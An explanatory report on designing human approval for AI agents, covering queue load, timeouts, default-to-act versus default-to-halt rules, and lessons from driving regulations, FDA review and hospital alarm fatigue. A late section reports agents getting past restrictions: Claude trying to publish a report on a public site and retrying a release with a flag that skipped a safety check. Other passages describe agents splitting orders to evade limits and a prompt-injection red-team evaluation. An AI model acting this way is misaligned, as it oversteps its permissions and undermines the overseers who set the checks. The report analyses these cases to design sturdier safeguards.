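A company can halve the number of approval requests by raising the approval limit, but then nobody reviews the orders below the new limit. Past decisions can show how much would be lost without those reviews. If managers approved every order between 50,000 and 70,000 euros last year, either those orders didn't need review or the managers weren't reading them, and rechecking a sample would show which.

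Besanson suggests giving the agent's model the rules in advance, so that it stops proposing actions that need approval when another would do. This takes longer instructions and more computing. The agent may also find a way around a rule, for example by splitting a large order into two small ones, so the software still has to enforce the limit. Besanson argues that when a queue is saturated, halving the requests helps more than hiring. In this example, halving them is only slightly better than hiring one manager, and hiring two would cut the average wait to about 20 seconds.

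Fewer escalations can also mean worse service. Salesforce, a business software company, celebrated when its own AI support agent passed only 1% of conversations to a human. It later raised that share to 5% to get better results for customers, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load*.

The escalation rate alone doesn't show how much work people have. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) reports that its clients' AI agents kept passing 32% of customer conversations to humans while handling 170 times as many chats. If a client went from 1,000 chats to 170,000, its escalations would rise from 320 to 54,400. The *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* describes the 170-fold rise as growth in the agents' share of service sessions, so many of these customers might otherwise have contacted a human, and the staff's total work may even have fallen. To find out,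 a company has to count the requests and the hours its staff spend on them.

Clearer requests also help, because a manager who doesn't have to look up the budget can finish sooner. But managers should still think as carefully about each request. If reviews get faster while managers catch fewer dummy requests, the company has shortened the queue by making worse decisions.

### Batching requests

The agent could present several orders to a manager together, or ask for approval of a whole plan, instead of interrupting for every order. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to read plans more critically, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

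Batching makes the first request wait for the last. At 18 requests an hour, the sixth request in a batch arrives almost 17 minutes after the first, so the first would expire before the manager saw it. Batching works better for actions with a deadline of hours or days. A single "approve all" button also makes it easy to miss one bad order among five good ones, so the manager should be able to reject items separately. If the agent changes its plan after approval, it needs a new decision on the changed part.

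### More reviewers

Hiring a third manager can reduce both waiting and fatigue, because the queue is shorter and each person handles fewer requests. The company has to pay for the extra salary, training and idle time. With three managers and 22 requests an hour, each manager is free for about 23 minutes of every hour. This spare time keeps the waits short, so they grow again if managers fill it with meetings. The new manager also needs the authority to approve 60,000 euros, which a company may not want to give to many people.

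Hiring may not keep up with growth either. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. Naito is writing about institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit documents and AI makes them easy to write. A company has more control, because it decides how many agents to run and what they may do.

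### AI review first

The Anthropic experiment is a good argument for having an automated check review requests before a person does. The check is fast and doesn't get tired, but it also missed 110 of the dangerous commands that people had missed. In a separate test, an improved version missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

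An AI reviewer also changes the mix of requests that reach people. If it settles the easiest 60% of the purchasing requests, the managers receive about nine an hour instead of 22, but these are the hard ones. If they take ten minutes each, the average wait falls from 26 minutes to 12. It would fall to less than one minute if the remaining requests were ordinary. A company that cuts its review staff by 60% because the AI handles 60% of requests would soon have a longer queue than before.

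People still need to be available for cases the automated check can't resolve. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If a fault in a shared tool caused this in many sessions at once, many people would suddenly have requests to review.

### Slowing the agents

Reid and colleagues write that one way groups of agents can fail is by overloading human oversight faster than people can intervene. An agent can create requests much faster than a person can read them, so it makes sense to limit how much the agents do based on how long the queue is.

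In the purchasing case, when both managers are busy, one becomes free every two and a half minutes on average. A request with three others waiting ahead of it will wait about ten minutes, which is the time limit. Once three requests are waiting, the software could stop agents from starting new large orders and let them continue with work that needs no approval. Someone has to decide in advance which orders can go ahead of the others, or an urgent order for hospital supplies could wait behind three for office furniture.

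Stopping the agents delays work, and the delay can be serious if they stop too late. In San Francisco, reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars already on the road still had to get off it. Waymo's new alert detects a sudden rise in requests, so staff have a chance to act while the queue is still short.

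## Should the agent act or halt when no reply arrives?

Some requests will reach their time limit unanswered, however short the queue is. The system then carries out its default action, which somebody has to choose in advance. The table shows six possible defaults for the 60,000 euro order, sent at 19:30 on a Friday and still undecided at 19:40.

| Default | What happens to the Friday order | Main drawback |
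|---|---|---|
| Deny | The software cancels the request, and the agent has to ask again on Monday | The company may lose a good order |
| Proceed | The order goes to the supplier at 19:40 | Nobody with authority has looked at it |
| Move to a safe state | The agent leaves its work in a condition that does no further harm, for example by postponing a delivery that depended on the order | Somebody has to work out that condition beforehand |
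| Do only the reversible part | The agent reserves the goods on terms that allow free cancellation until Monday | Many actions have no reversible part |
| Pass to a backup | The request goes to another person who may approve it | The backup may not answer either |
| Keep waiting | The request stays open all weekend | Prices and stock may change, and people may forget it |

A company can combine these approaches. The software might try to reach a backup person for ten minutes, then reserve the goods, then drop the reservation at noon on Monday if nobody has decided by then. The last step must run automatically, because the backup may be asleep too.

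Waiting is risky because the facts behind the request go out of date. In Besanson's sample file, the agent's purchase-order data is stale after 60 seconds and its supplier records after 24 hours. If a manager approved the Friday order on Monday morning, both would be long out of date. Before sending the order, the software should check the price, the budget and the supplier's status again, and return to the manager if any of them has changed.

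### When acting is worth the risk

When no reply arrives, an agent with a default-to-act rule goes ahead with the proposed action, while one with a default-to-halt rule does not. Which rule is better depends on how likely the action is to be right and how much harm would come from wrongly acting or wrongly halting.

Let p be the chance that an informed owner would approve the action. Let L be the loss from taking a wrong action, and D the loss from holding back a right one. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it halts, it holds back a right action with probability p, so the expected loss is p × D. Acting is better when

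(1 − p) × L < p × D

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + D)

Suppose the agent wants to book a nonrefundable courier for 200 euros, and missing the collection would cost 100 euros. Acting is better if p, the probability that an informed owner would approve the booking, is above 200/300, or 67%. If an informed owner would approve 80% of such bookings, acting loses 40 euros on average and halting loses 80, so the agent should book the courier.

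Suppose the company could recover none of the 60,000 euros if the Friday order were wrong, and waiting until Monday would cost 500 euros. The threshold is then 60,000/60,500, or 99.2%. The agent should halt unless fewer than one in 121 such orders would be wrong.

The threshold changes a great deal with the terms of the order.

| Terms | L | D | Act only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, and delay costs little | 60,000 | 500 | 99.2% |
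| The supplier takes goods back for a 10% fee | 6,000 | 500 | 92.3% |
| No refund, but delay stops a production line | 60,000 | 20,000 | 75% |
| Free cancellation until Monday, apart from 50 euros of staff time | 50 | 500 | 9% |

Doing only the reversible part is attractive because the loss is 50 euros, as the last row shows, but that holds only if somebody reviews the reservation in time. If nobody does, and the reservation turns into a firm order on Monday, the company faces the outcome in the first row.

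Companies often find it easier to compare the two losses than to put a price on each. In Besanson's sample file, placing a bad order costs 50 times as much as blocking a good one, which gives a threshold of 50/51, or 98%.

The formula can't represent a duty to get approval, a point Besanson makes with an inequality of the same form. Suppose an action gains G when it goes well and the designer adds a penalty M for breaking a rule. An agent that maximises its expected reward will take the action whenever the chance of breaking the rule is below G / (G + M). Raising the penalty lowers that limit but never brings it to zero, so the agent will always accept a small enough chance of breaking the rule.

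The same thing can happen with large orders. If 0.5% of unanswered orders were wrong, sending 1,000 of them would lose 300,000 euros, while holding them all would lose 497,500. By the formula, the agent should send them, even though the law or company policy required a manager to approve each one. The formula should guide only decisions that the company is free to leave to the agent.

### Why 97% is the wrong number for the order

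Approval records could supply a value for p. Anthropic found a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. Even if that rate applied to the Friday order, it would be too low to justify acting, because acting would lose 1,800 euros on average (3% of 60,000) and halting would lose 485.

The figure also covers different decisions from those in the purchasing check. Most of the commands were probably routine, while the check selects orders because they are large. Even within Claude Code, the rate falls to 61% for plans. Anthropic's experiment with testers also showed that approvals aren't always informed.

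A company could instead use its own past orders, but it would need about 360 similar orders, all of them right, to be reasonably confident of clearing a 99.2% threshold. If 0.83% of orders were wrong, a run that long without a bad one would happen only 5% of the time. At two large orders a week, 360 orders would take about three and a half years. Somebody would also have to recheck each order properly, since the original approval may have been careless.

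A model asked to estimate p can read permission into things people never agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous beyond its instructions. The automated check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to it overwriting the project's history. The 17% is a rough figure because there were only 52 cases, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. But an agent deciding whether its absent manager would say yes has to make the same kind of judgement.

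### The case for halting

Besanson requires a default-to-halt rule for escalations, under which the software treats an action as denied if nobody can answer within the reversibility window. Besanson argues that the opposite rule would switch off human review whenever reviewers were too busy, which is when the company needs it most.

At 22 requests an hour, about one in eight requests in the purchasing queue expires unread. If the agent acted by default, it would send out two or three unreviewed orders of at least 50,000 euros every hour. Halting by default would delay those orders instead, and the company would learn from the complaints that it had too few reviewers.

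Default-to-act also helps people avoid review. A planner with a doubtful order could submit it on a Friday evening. An attacker could flood the managers with harmless requests until a harmful one expired without review. If silence blocks the action, the attacker can still delay good orders, but can't get a bad one approved this way.

Besanson's design lets each rule have its own window. In the sample file, large orders get ten minutes, while orders from new suppliers get four hours and go to a different group, which works from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. A request sent to that group outside those hours can still be answered if its window lasts until the office opens, which on a weekday morning means it must arrive after 05:00. An agent that can read the group's hours could hold its question until morning instead of asking at 20:00 and being denied automatically.

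Ending the whole run on a timeout seems harsher than necessary. A rejection doesn't end the run, so the company loses more work when a manager doesn't answer than when the manager says no. The software could deny the large order and still let the agent finish comparing prices for the office paper.

### What halting costs

The main objection to default-to-halt is that blocking an action can also do harm, as the stalled taxis in San Francisco showed. If the order is for hospital supplies, a weekend's delay may harm patients. D is then large, and the formula may favour acting even when L is also large.

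Stopping also wastes work. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic tried to avoid this by letting the agent continue after a check blocks an action. The check returns its reason, and Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every mistaken block ended the run, about 63% of runs with 250 checked actions would end early (1 − 0.996²⁵⁰, assuming the mistakes are independent). Because Claude can try again, a mistaken block usually leads to only one extra attempt.

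People who find the stops annoying may remove them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let shell commands through. Nearly all of these rules allowed almost any command.

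The risk of switching checks off depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to hide malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the coding agent Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review mode on. Against the latest Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with checks bypassed and none in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison between companies may not hold. The gap between Codex's two modes is still a reason to keep checks tolerable enough that people leave them on.

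A company can avoid some halts, without treating silence as approval, by granting standing permissions. For example, a manager could approve in advance any order from one named supplier up to 60,000 euros this quarter. The Friday order would then need no reply, because somebody with authority had already approved it. AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It puts financial transactions in a higher-risk class, for which standing permissions should be unavailable or need regular renewal.

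### Why a safe state may not be a standstill

A car on a motorway can't simply stop when its driver ignores a request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the system encounters something it can't handle, such as roadworks, it prompts the driver to take over.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver is watching a film on the car's screen, the system turns the film off. Within four seconds, the system must make the request more insistent. The car may slow down but generally may not stop. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. It may begin immediately if there is a severe fault.

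In this manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights, normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the least risky place it can reach. If the system can change lanes, that may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane. It stays there until a person moves it.

The regulation also requires a car that can predict it will need the driver, for example at a motorway exit, to alert them early enough that it can stop completely before the exit if they don't respond. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at the normal maximum braking. The alert must therefore come at least 520 metres ahead, or further if the car brakes more gently.

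An agent should ask early enough that it can still back out safely if no reply arrives. Suppose a manager has 10 minutes to answer, and undoing a half-finished data transfer takes 20 minutes. If the database closes at 22:00, the agent must ask by 21:30. If it asks at 21:45 and gets no reply, it will still be undoing the transfer when the database closes.

The car also checks that the driver is available, by looking for signs such as blinking or head movements. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning and, if the driver remains unavailable for 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over. An agent could similarly check the duty rota before it starts a job that will need approval. On Friday, a check at 19:30 would have shown that both procurement managers had gone home.

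For a software agent, reaching a safe state may take several actions. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and asks for permission to delete the old copies. If it halts halfway through the move, some customers may be unable to log in. A safer default would be to send everyone back to the old database and keep the old copies. The agent needs permission for those steps in advance, and the company should rehearse them, because nobody will be there to help when the default takes effect.

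In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith applies a similar standard to driverless taxis waiting for remote help. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a low-risk stopping place, from one that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. In the industry's classification, level 4 cars can handle such situations without a person, while level 3 cars need someone ready to take over. Smith says a taxi that pauses in the lane arguably belongs in level 3.

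Smith has also urged the industry for years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". Without one, a company could use the term for almost any stop. The term "safe state" could be just as vague in an agent's settings, so the settings should describe a condition that somebody can check, such as "all customers can log in and no payment is half finished".

Some of the stalled taxis blocked other taxis, and Smith points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. A state that is safe for one agent can therefore be unsafe for a group. One purchasing agent that reserves goods over the weekend does little harm, but 50 doing so at once could tie up the company's whole budget or a supplier's entire stock.

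### When silence counts as permission

Acting without a reply is not always reckless. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, if the FDA does not reply, the company may begin the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application. The FDA can also allow an earlier start or order a "clinical hold", which prevents the trial from starting.

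The FDA has good opportunities to object. It notifies the company in writing of the date it received the application, so both sides know when the 30 days end. It can order a hold by telephone and explain the reasons in writing up to 30 days later. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to the people in the trial, unqualified researchers, and too little information to judge the risks. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the procedures for holds reflect how little time reviewers have. The FDA can also suspend a trial after the deadline has passed and the trial has begun.

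Once the FDA has ordered a hold, the company can no longer treat the agency's silence as permission. The FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its concerns, but even if it misses that deadline, the company must wait for permission. Trials that use an exception from informed consent, as some emergency research does, always need the FDA's written authorisation before they start, according to a copy of the regulations published by CustomsMobile. If the FDA proposes to terminate an application and the company doesn't respond in time, the termination goes ahead.

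The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has a more informal version called lazy consensus. Somebody announces a plan, such as a bug fix, on the project's mailing list and carries it out if nobody objects. The usual wait is 72 hours, according to the foundation's guide to decision-making. The foundation recommends at least that long for formal votes, so that people can take part wherever they live.

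Objecting takes only an email, but the objector has to give a reason. When a project votes on a code change, a single vote against it blocks the change if the voter explains the technical problem. Projects that require review before any change can't use lazy consensus for code. Lazy consensus also isn't enough to publish a new release, which needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* describes a release as an important, binding decision that is hard to reverse.

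In both systems, the people who might object know about the proposal and have days or weeks to examine it. Objecting is easy and has an effect, and the riskiest decisions still need an explicit yes. The Friday order has none of these advantages, since two off-duty managers have ten minutes to notice a message about a payment the company may not get back.

How much silence reveals depends on how often people would have objected to a bad proposal. Suppose that an informed owner would approve 90% of an agent's proposals. Let r be the share of bad proposals that draw an objection in time, and suppose nobody objects to good ones. If a proposal has drawn no objection, the chance that it is good is

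0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r))

| Share of bad proposals that draw an objection (r) | Chance that an unopposed proposal is good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 97.8% |
| 92.5% | 99.2% |

If nobody is reading, r is zero and silence leaves the company's initial 90% unchanged. The Friday order would meet its threshold only if the managers caught more than 92.5% of bad orders within ten minutes. The courier booking's threshold is only 67%, so the agent could go ahead at 90% even if nobody had read the notice.

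The drug rules and Apache's guidance are useful examples of how to design such a rule, but neither includes figures on how many bad proposals get through, so they don't prove that silence is reliable. A company can measure r itself with dummy proposals, as it does when testing its reviewers.

An agent might reasonably use default-to-act to change the company's paper supplier. It could announce the change on Tuesday and carry it out on Friday if nobody objects, using a contract that the company can cancel within 30 days. The notice should go to a named owner, and the three days should start only when the owner acknowledges it. Otherwise they could pass while the owner is on holiday.

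The company also needs to limit how many such notices its agents send. If each takes five minutes to read, two managers who did nothing else could read 576 in three eight-hour days. A group of agents could post that many in minutes, and the managers' silence would then mean only that they hadn't caught up.

### What current products do with an unanswered request

Most agent products and guidance default to some form of halting when no reply arrives, but they differ in whether the agent ends its work, waits or tries somebody else.

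| Product or guidance | What happens when a decision needs a person |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode, user present | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the model stops and the user takes over approvals |
| Claude Code in auto mode, no user present | After the same number of blocks, the process ends |
| OpenAI's agent-building kit | The run pauses, and the developer's application can save it and resume it after a decision |
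| LangChain's agent framework, which runs on LangGraph | In its newer mode, an unanswered interrupt stays pending |
| AWS's guidance | After a timeout, the request goes to a second reviewer or management, or the system falls back to a safe action, usually blocking |

None of these lets the action proceed when nobody replies. But a run that stays paused can leave a customer waiting for weeks, and AWS lists approval steps without a timeout as a common mistake. Developers who use OpenAI's or LangChain's tools should therefore set a time limit in their own application and decide what happens when it passes.

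Ending the process keeps the agent from doing anything more, but it leaves the work in whatever state it had reached. This is probably fine if the agent was editing files on a developer's laptop. If it had paid half of a company's suppliers, somebody would still have to find out which suppliers had been paid.

A developer can also create a default by accident. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, regularly checks that each session is responding. AWS warns that if a program can't answer these checks while it waits for a reviewer, the service ends the session after 15 minutes. If a manager takes 20 minutes to approve the order, the session could end before the agent can send it.

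Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that stopping for human input during a long task can take a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and working productively in the meantime. It also asks for special caution about destructive actions, because a pause is usually most worthwhile just before one. This fits the decision rule, since L is small for reversible choices and large for destructive ones.

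An agent trying to stay productive may treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. In October 2026, Anthropic reported cases from its evaluations and internal use in which Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic's reports on auto mode include similar examples. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped the attempt and asked the user what to do next. In another, an agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic says auto mode would block that too.

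When auto mode blocks an action, it also tells Claude to look for a safer method and not to evade the block. The limits of three and 20 blocks are there in case Claude keeps trying anyway. A company that wants the Friday order to wait should therefore enforce this in the purchasing system rather than rely on telling the agent to wait. The system should refuse any order of 50,000 euros or more that has no recorded approval, whichever tool or account the agent uses to send it.

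## What do hospital alarms and test results teach?

Hospitals have sent automatic warnings to busy staff for decades, and researchers have counted how many of those warnings got a response. Bedside alarms and abnormal test results both resemble an AI agent's escalations. An alarm may need a response within minutes, like the Friday order. A test result can often wait days, but somebody has to receive it and decide what to do.

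### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors in intensive care track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm for 461 adults in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014).

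Of more than 2.5 million alarms, most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That came to 187 a day for each bed, or one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms about six types of heart-rhythm problem and judged 88.8% of them false. For example, they counted an alarm as false if the monitor signaled that a heart had stopped but the blood-pressure trace still showed a pulse.

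Correct alarms often needed no response either. Of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. A more accurate monitor would still have sounded for those. Similarly, a purchasing agent can correctly flag an order as over the approval limit even when no manager needs to see the request.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set at least six types of alarm to show silent text, but in these units they made a sound. One of them was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Some patients have atrial fibrillation all the time, and their monitors kept reporting it. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. An agent that keeps running into the same fault could likewise send one message when the fault appears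 and another when it clears.

Clinicians who hear too many false or irrelevant alarms may stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. In a 2010 case, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Do false alarms slow nurses down?

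Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras in each room, to find out whether needless alarms delay the response to later ones (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). They classed an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and called for treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and only 1.0% on the general ward.

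The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the same patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
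|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, responses became slower throughout. On the ward, the typical response to patients with the most alarms was no slower than to those with the fewest, but the slowest tenth of responses took more than an hour. A company that tracks only the typical reply time to its agents' requests could miss such delays.

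Alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the patients were. A nurse might respond slowly because of a demanding patient next door. The top row for intensive care is also based on 70 alarms, and the bottom row on only 27.

Nurses may also have been making a sensible guess. If a patient's last 80 alarms needed no action, the next one probably doesn't either. A larger study by the same group supports this reading. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, it covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours. The hospital reports an average response time of seven minutes, while PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a US government summary, reports over ten. Nurses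 responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, but fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, so that figure comes from a small number of cases.

The larger study did find signs of fatigue, since responses slowed slightly with each hour of the shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, perhaps because they had not yet learned to discount alarms.

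People can only set priorities if the message contains enough information to judge urgency. On the ward in the 2015 study, the text sent to a nurse's phone gave the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong. A manager whose phone shows only "Approval needed" likewise can't tell the 60,000 euro order from a routine one without opening the message.

*Perceptually Discriminating the Highest Priority Alarms Reduces Response Time* (Hansen, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) studied four hospitals that made emergency alarms sound different from the rest. Nurses responded 15% to 59% faster, according to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center. The hospitals also suppressed redundant and probably false alarms, so the distinct sounds may account for only part of the gain.

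### Passing an alarm to a second person

A hospital can have its software pass an alarm to someone else if the first person doesn't take it. AAMI (2017), an association for medical technology, describes how to design such a system and gives examples in which the escalation path depends on how urgent the alarm is.

| Problem | First recipient | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor wire has come off | Care assistant, after 30 seconds | The patient's nurse is alerted a minute later if the assistant hasn't dealt with it |
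| The heart rate is too high | The patient's nurse, at once | The charge nurse, who runs the shift, is alerted when the nurse declines |
| The heart has stopped | The patient's nurse and the charge nurse, both at once | They respond immediately |

In the second example, the nurse is in another patient's room, wearing an isolation gown, and declines the alarm on her phone. The system can then alert the charge nurse without waiting for a timeout. A "decline" button would help with the Friday order too. If the first manager pressed it at 19:31, the backup would have nine minutes to decide.

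When a patient's heart stops, the hospital in the example alerts two people at once, despite the risk that each leaves it to the other, because a delay could be fatal and an unnecessary trip does little harm. For a purchasing request, a delay is seldom so much worse than an unnecessary alert, so contacting one person first is usually better.

Forwarding alarms can also move the overload to the backup. AAMI asks whether a single charge nurse could handle every unaccepted alarm on the floor, and what happens if that nurse is busy. At some hospitals without automatic forwarding, nurses hand over their alarms before a break, which works only if they remember and somebody is free.

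Hospital software can require customers to decide in advance who receives alarms. Vocera's *Alarm Escalations*, the documentation for a hospital communication system, says that customers must set up escalation rules before the system can send alarms to handheld devices. Agent toolkits could similarly block an approval step until the developer enters a recipient and a backup. The requirement doesn't guarantee a good choice, because one of Vocera's options is to alert every nurse in the unit.

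The evidence that a second recipient helps is weaker than the evidence that there are too many alarms. In a study published in 2014, Maria Cvach and colleagues tested a pager system with a backup recipient for six months on two surgical units at Johns Hopkins Hospital. High-priority alarms became shorter and less frequent, and nurses thought they were responding faster.

The backup probably doesn't explain the whole change. Alerting a second nurse could end an alarm sooner, but it probably wouldn't prevent the next one. Relias Media's *Bedside alarms reduced up to 74% in some units* reports that units at the hospital had also adjusted their alarm limits so that nurses received only actionable alarms. To isolate the backup's effect, a hospital would have to give all units the same limits, add a backup in a randomly chosen half, and compare response times.

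Newer research has not settled the matter. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a 2025 study of two intensive-care units, reports that average response times rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 in the other after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue. The analysis left out responses slower than 20 seconds, which are the ones most likely to harm a patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues that drew on 13 articles, describes physical and psychological harm to nurses, worse work performance and risks to patients, but doesn't test remedies.

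### What hospital accreditation requires

Many US hospitals rely on accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects them. Since January 2026, its *National Performance Goals* (2025) have included a goal that the hospital "improves the safety of clinical alarm systems". These goals replaced an older set of safety goals and introduced no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

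Under the older alarm goal, a hospital had to identify its most important alarms and train its staff to manage them. It also needed policies on who could change an alarm's limits, who could switch it off and who had to respond. The goal did not cap the number of alarms or set a response time, so a hospital could comply and still have a noisy ward.

A company could adopt the same policies for its agents. It is easy to overlook who may change a limit. If any developer can raise the approval threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 euros, one of them can remove the Friday order from human review without asking the procurement managers.

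### The screening results that went to the laboratory

A missed test result draws less attention than a missed alarm. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) studied how clinicians followed up on positive results from a test for hidden blood in the stool, which can be an early sign of bowel cancer. A patient with a positive result usually needs a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. At a Veterans Affairs hospital in Houston, the software was supposed to alert the patient's primary care clinician to every positive result, but 40% of the alerts had no recorded response after two weeks.

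The cause was a workaround by laboratory staff. Patients took the test cards home and many never returned them, so the laboratory entered an order only when a card came back. The software required the name of the ordering clinician, but the card often didn't show who had handed it out. Staff therefore entered one of their colleagues, expecting the software to also send a copy to the patient's primary care clinician.

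A wrong setting stopped copies of the alerts from going out, so over a third of the positive results never reached the primary care clinician. The laboratory employee received the alerts and didn't know that nobody else had. Singh and colleagues could not determine when or how the error entered the system.

The hospital corrected the setting on 28 November 2008. The researchers compared how many positive results from before and after the correction had no follow-up within 30 days.

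| Who appeared as the ordering clinician | No timely follow-up before the repair | No timely follow-up after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory employee | 29.9% of 117 alerts | 5.4% of 55 alerts |
| Somebody else | 4.5% of 243 alerts | 6.6% of 75 alerts |

The second row makes this more convincing than most before-and-after studies. Follow-up improved only for the results that had been going to the wrong person, whereas it should have improved for both groups if clinicians had become more careful that winter. The improvement held throughout the four months that the researchers kept checking.

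Before the repair, about 70% of the misrouted results got timely follow-up anyway, which may be why the fault went unnoticed. No patient in the study had a delayed cancer diagnosis, but the researchers called clinicians about results with no recorded action, and their calls may have prevented some delays. The study covered only one hospital and its clinics.

Singh and colleagues recommend monitoring delivery continuously. For comparison, they cite FedEx, which reportedly tracks 99.6% of its packages reliably. At that rate, a hospital with 800 positive results a year would lose track of about three.

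### Alerts that clinicians read but don't act on

A correctly addressed result can still get lost among other messages. For *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011), Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues held focus groups with 44 staff at two Veterans Affairs centres. One clinician described getting 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each, which comes to 2 to 3.5 hours a day, with no time set aside for it. Another had counted 150 alerts in a day.

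Some alerts were copies about other departments' work. A clinician who kept receiving a surgeon's alerts complained that "everybody expects us to be the backup". Each department may think copying primary care is a sensible precaution, but the primary care clinician gets copies from all of them. A company could create the same problem for its head of purchasing by making them the backup for every agent.

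The alert software was also hard to use well. One clinician learned only after eight years that it could sort alerts by patient. It couldn't track a case after someone had processed the alert, so clinicians kept paper reminders or left their notes unsigned to make the system alert them again. The researchers chose some participants for missing many alerts and others for missing few, so the groups don't show how common these complaints were.

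In earlier work on more than 2,500 alerts, the same researchers found no significant relationship between acknowledging an alert and following it up in time. A clinician can open a result, mean to deal with it later, and not get to it in time, like the manager who acknowledged the restaurant's Friday order.

Responsibility for test results is still unclear in many places. *Communicating blood test results in primary care* (Nankervis, Huntley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies and found that clinicians, other staff and patients disagreed about who had to follow up a result. Most of the evidence for this disagreement came from interviews and similar research. None of the 71 studies was a randomised controlled trial of a way to communicate results, and most were of poor quality, so the review identifies a common problem but doesn't establish the best solution.

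### Rules for critical results

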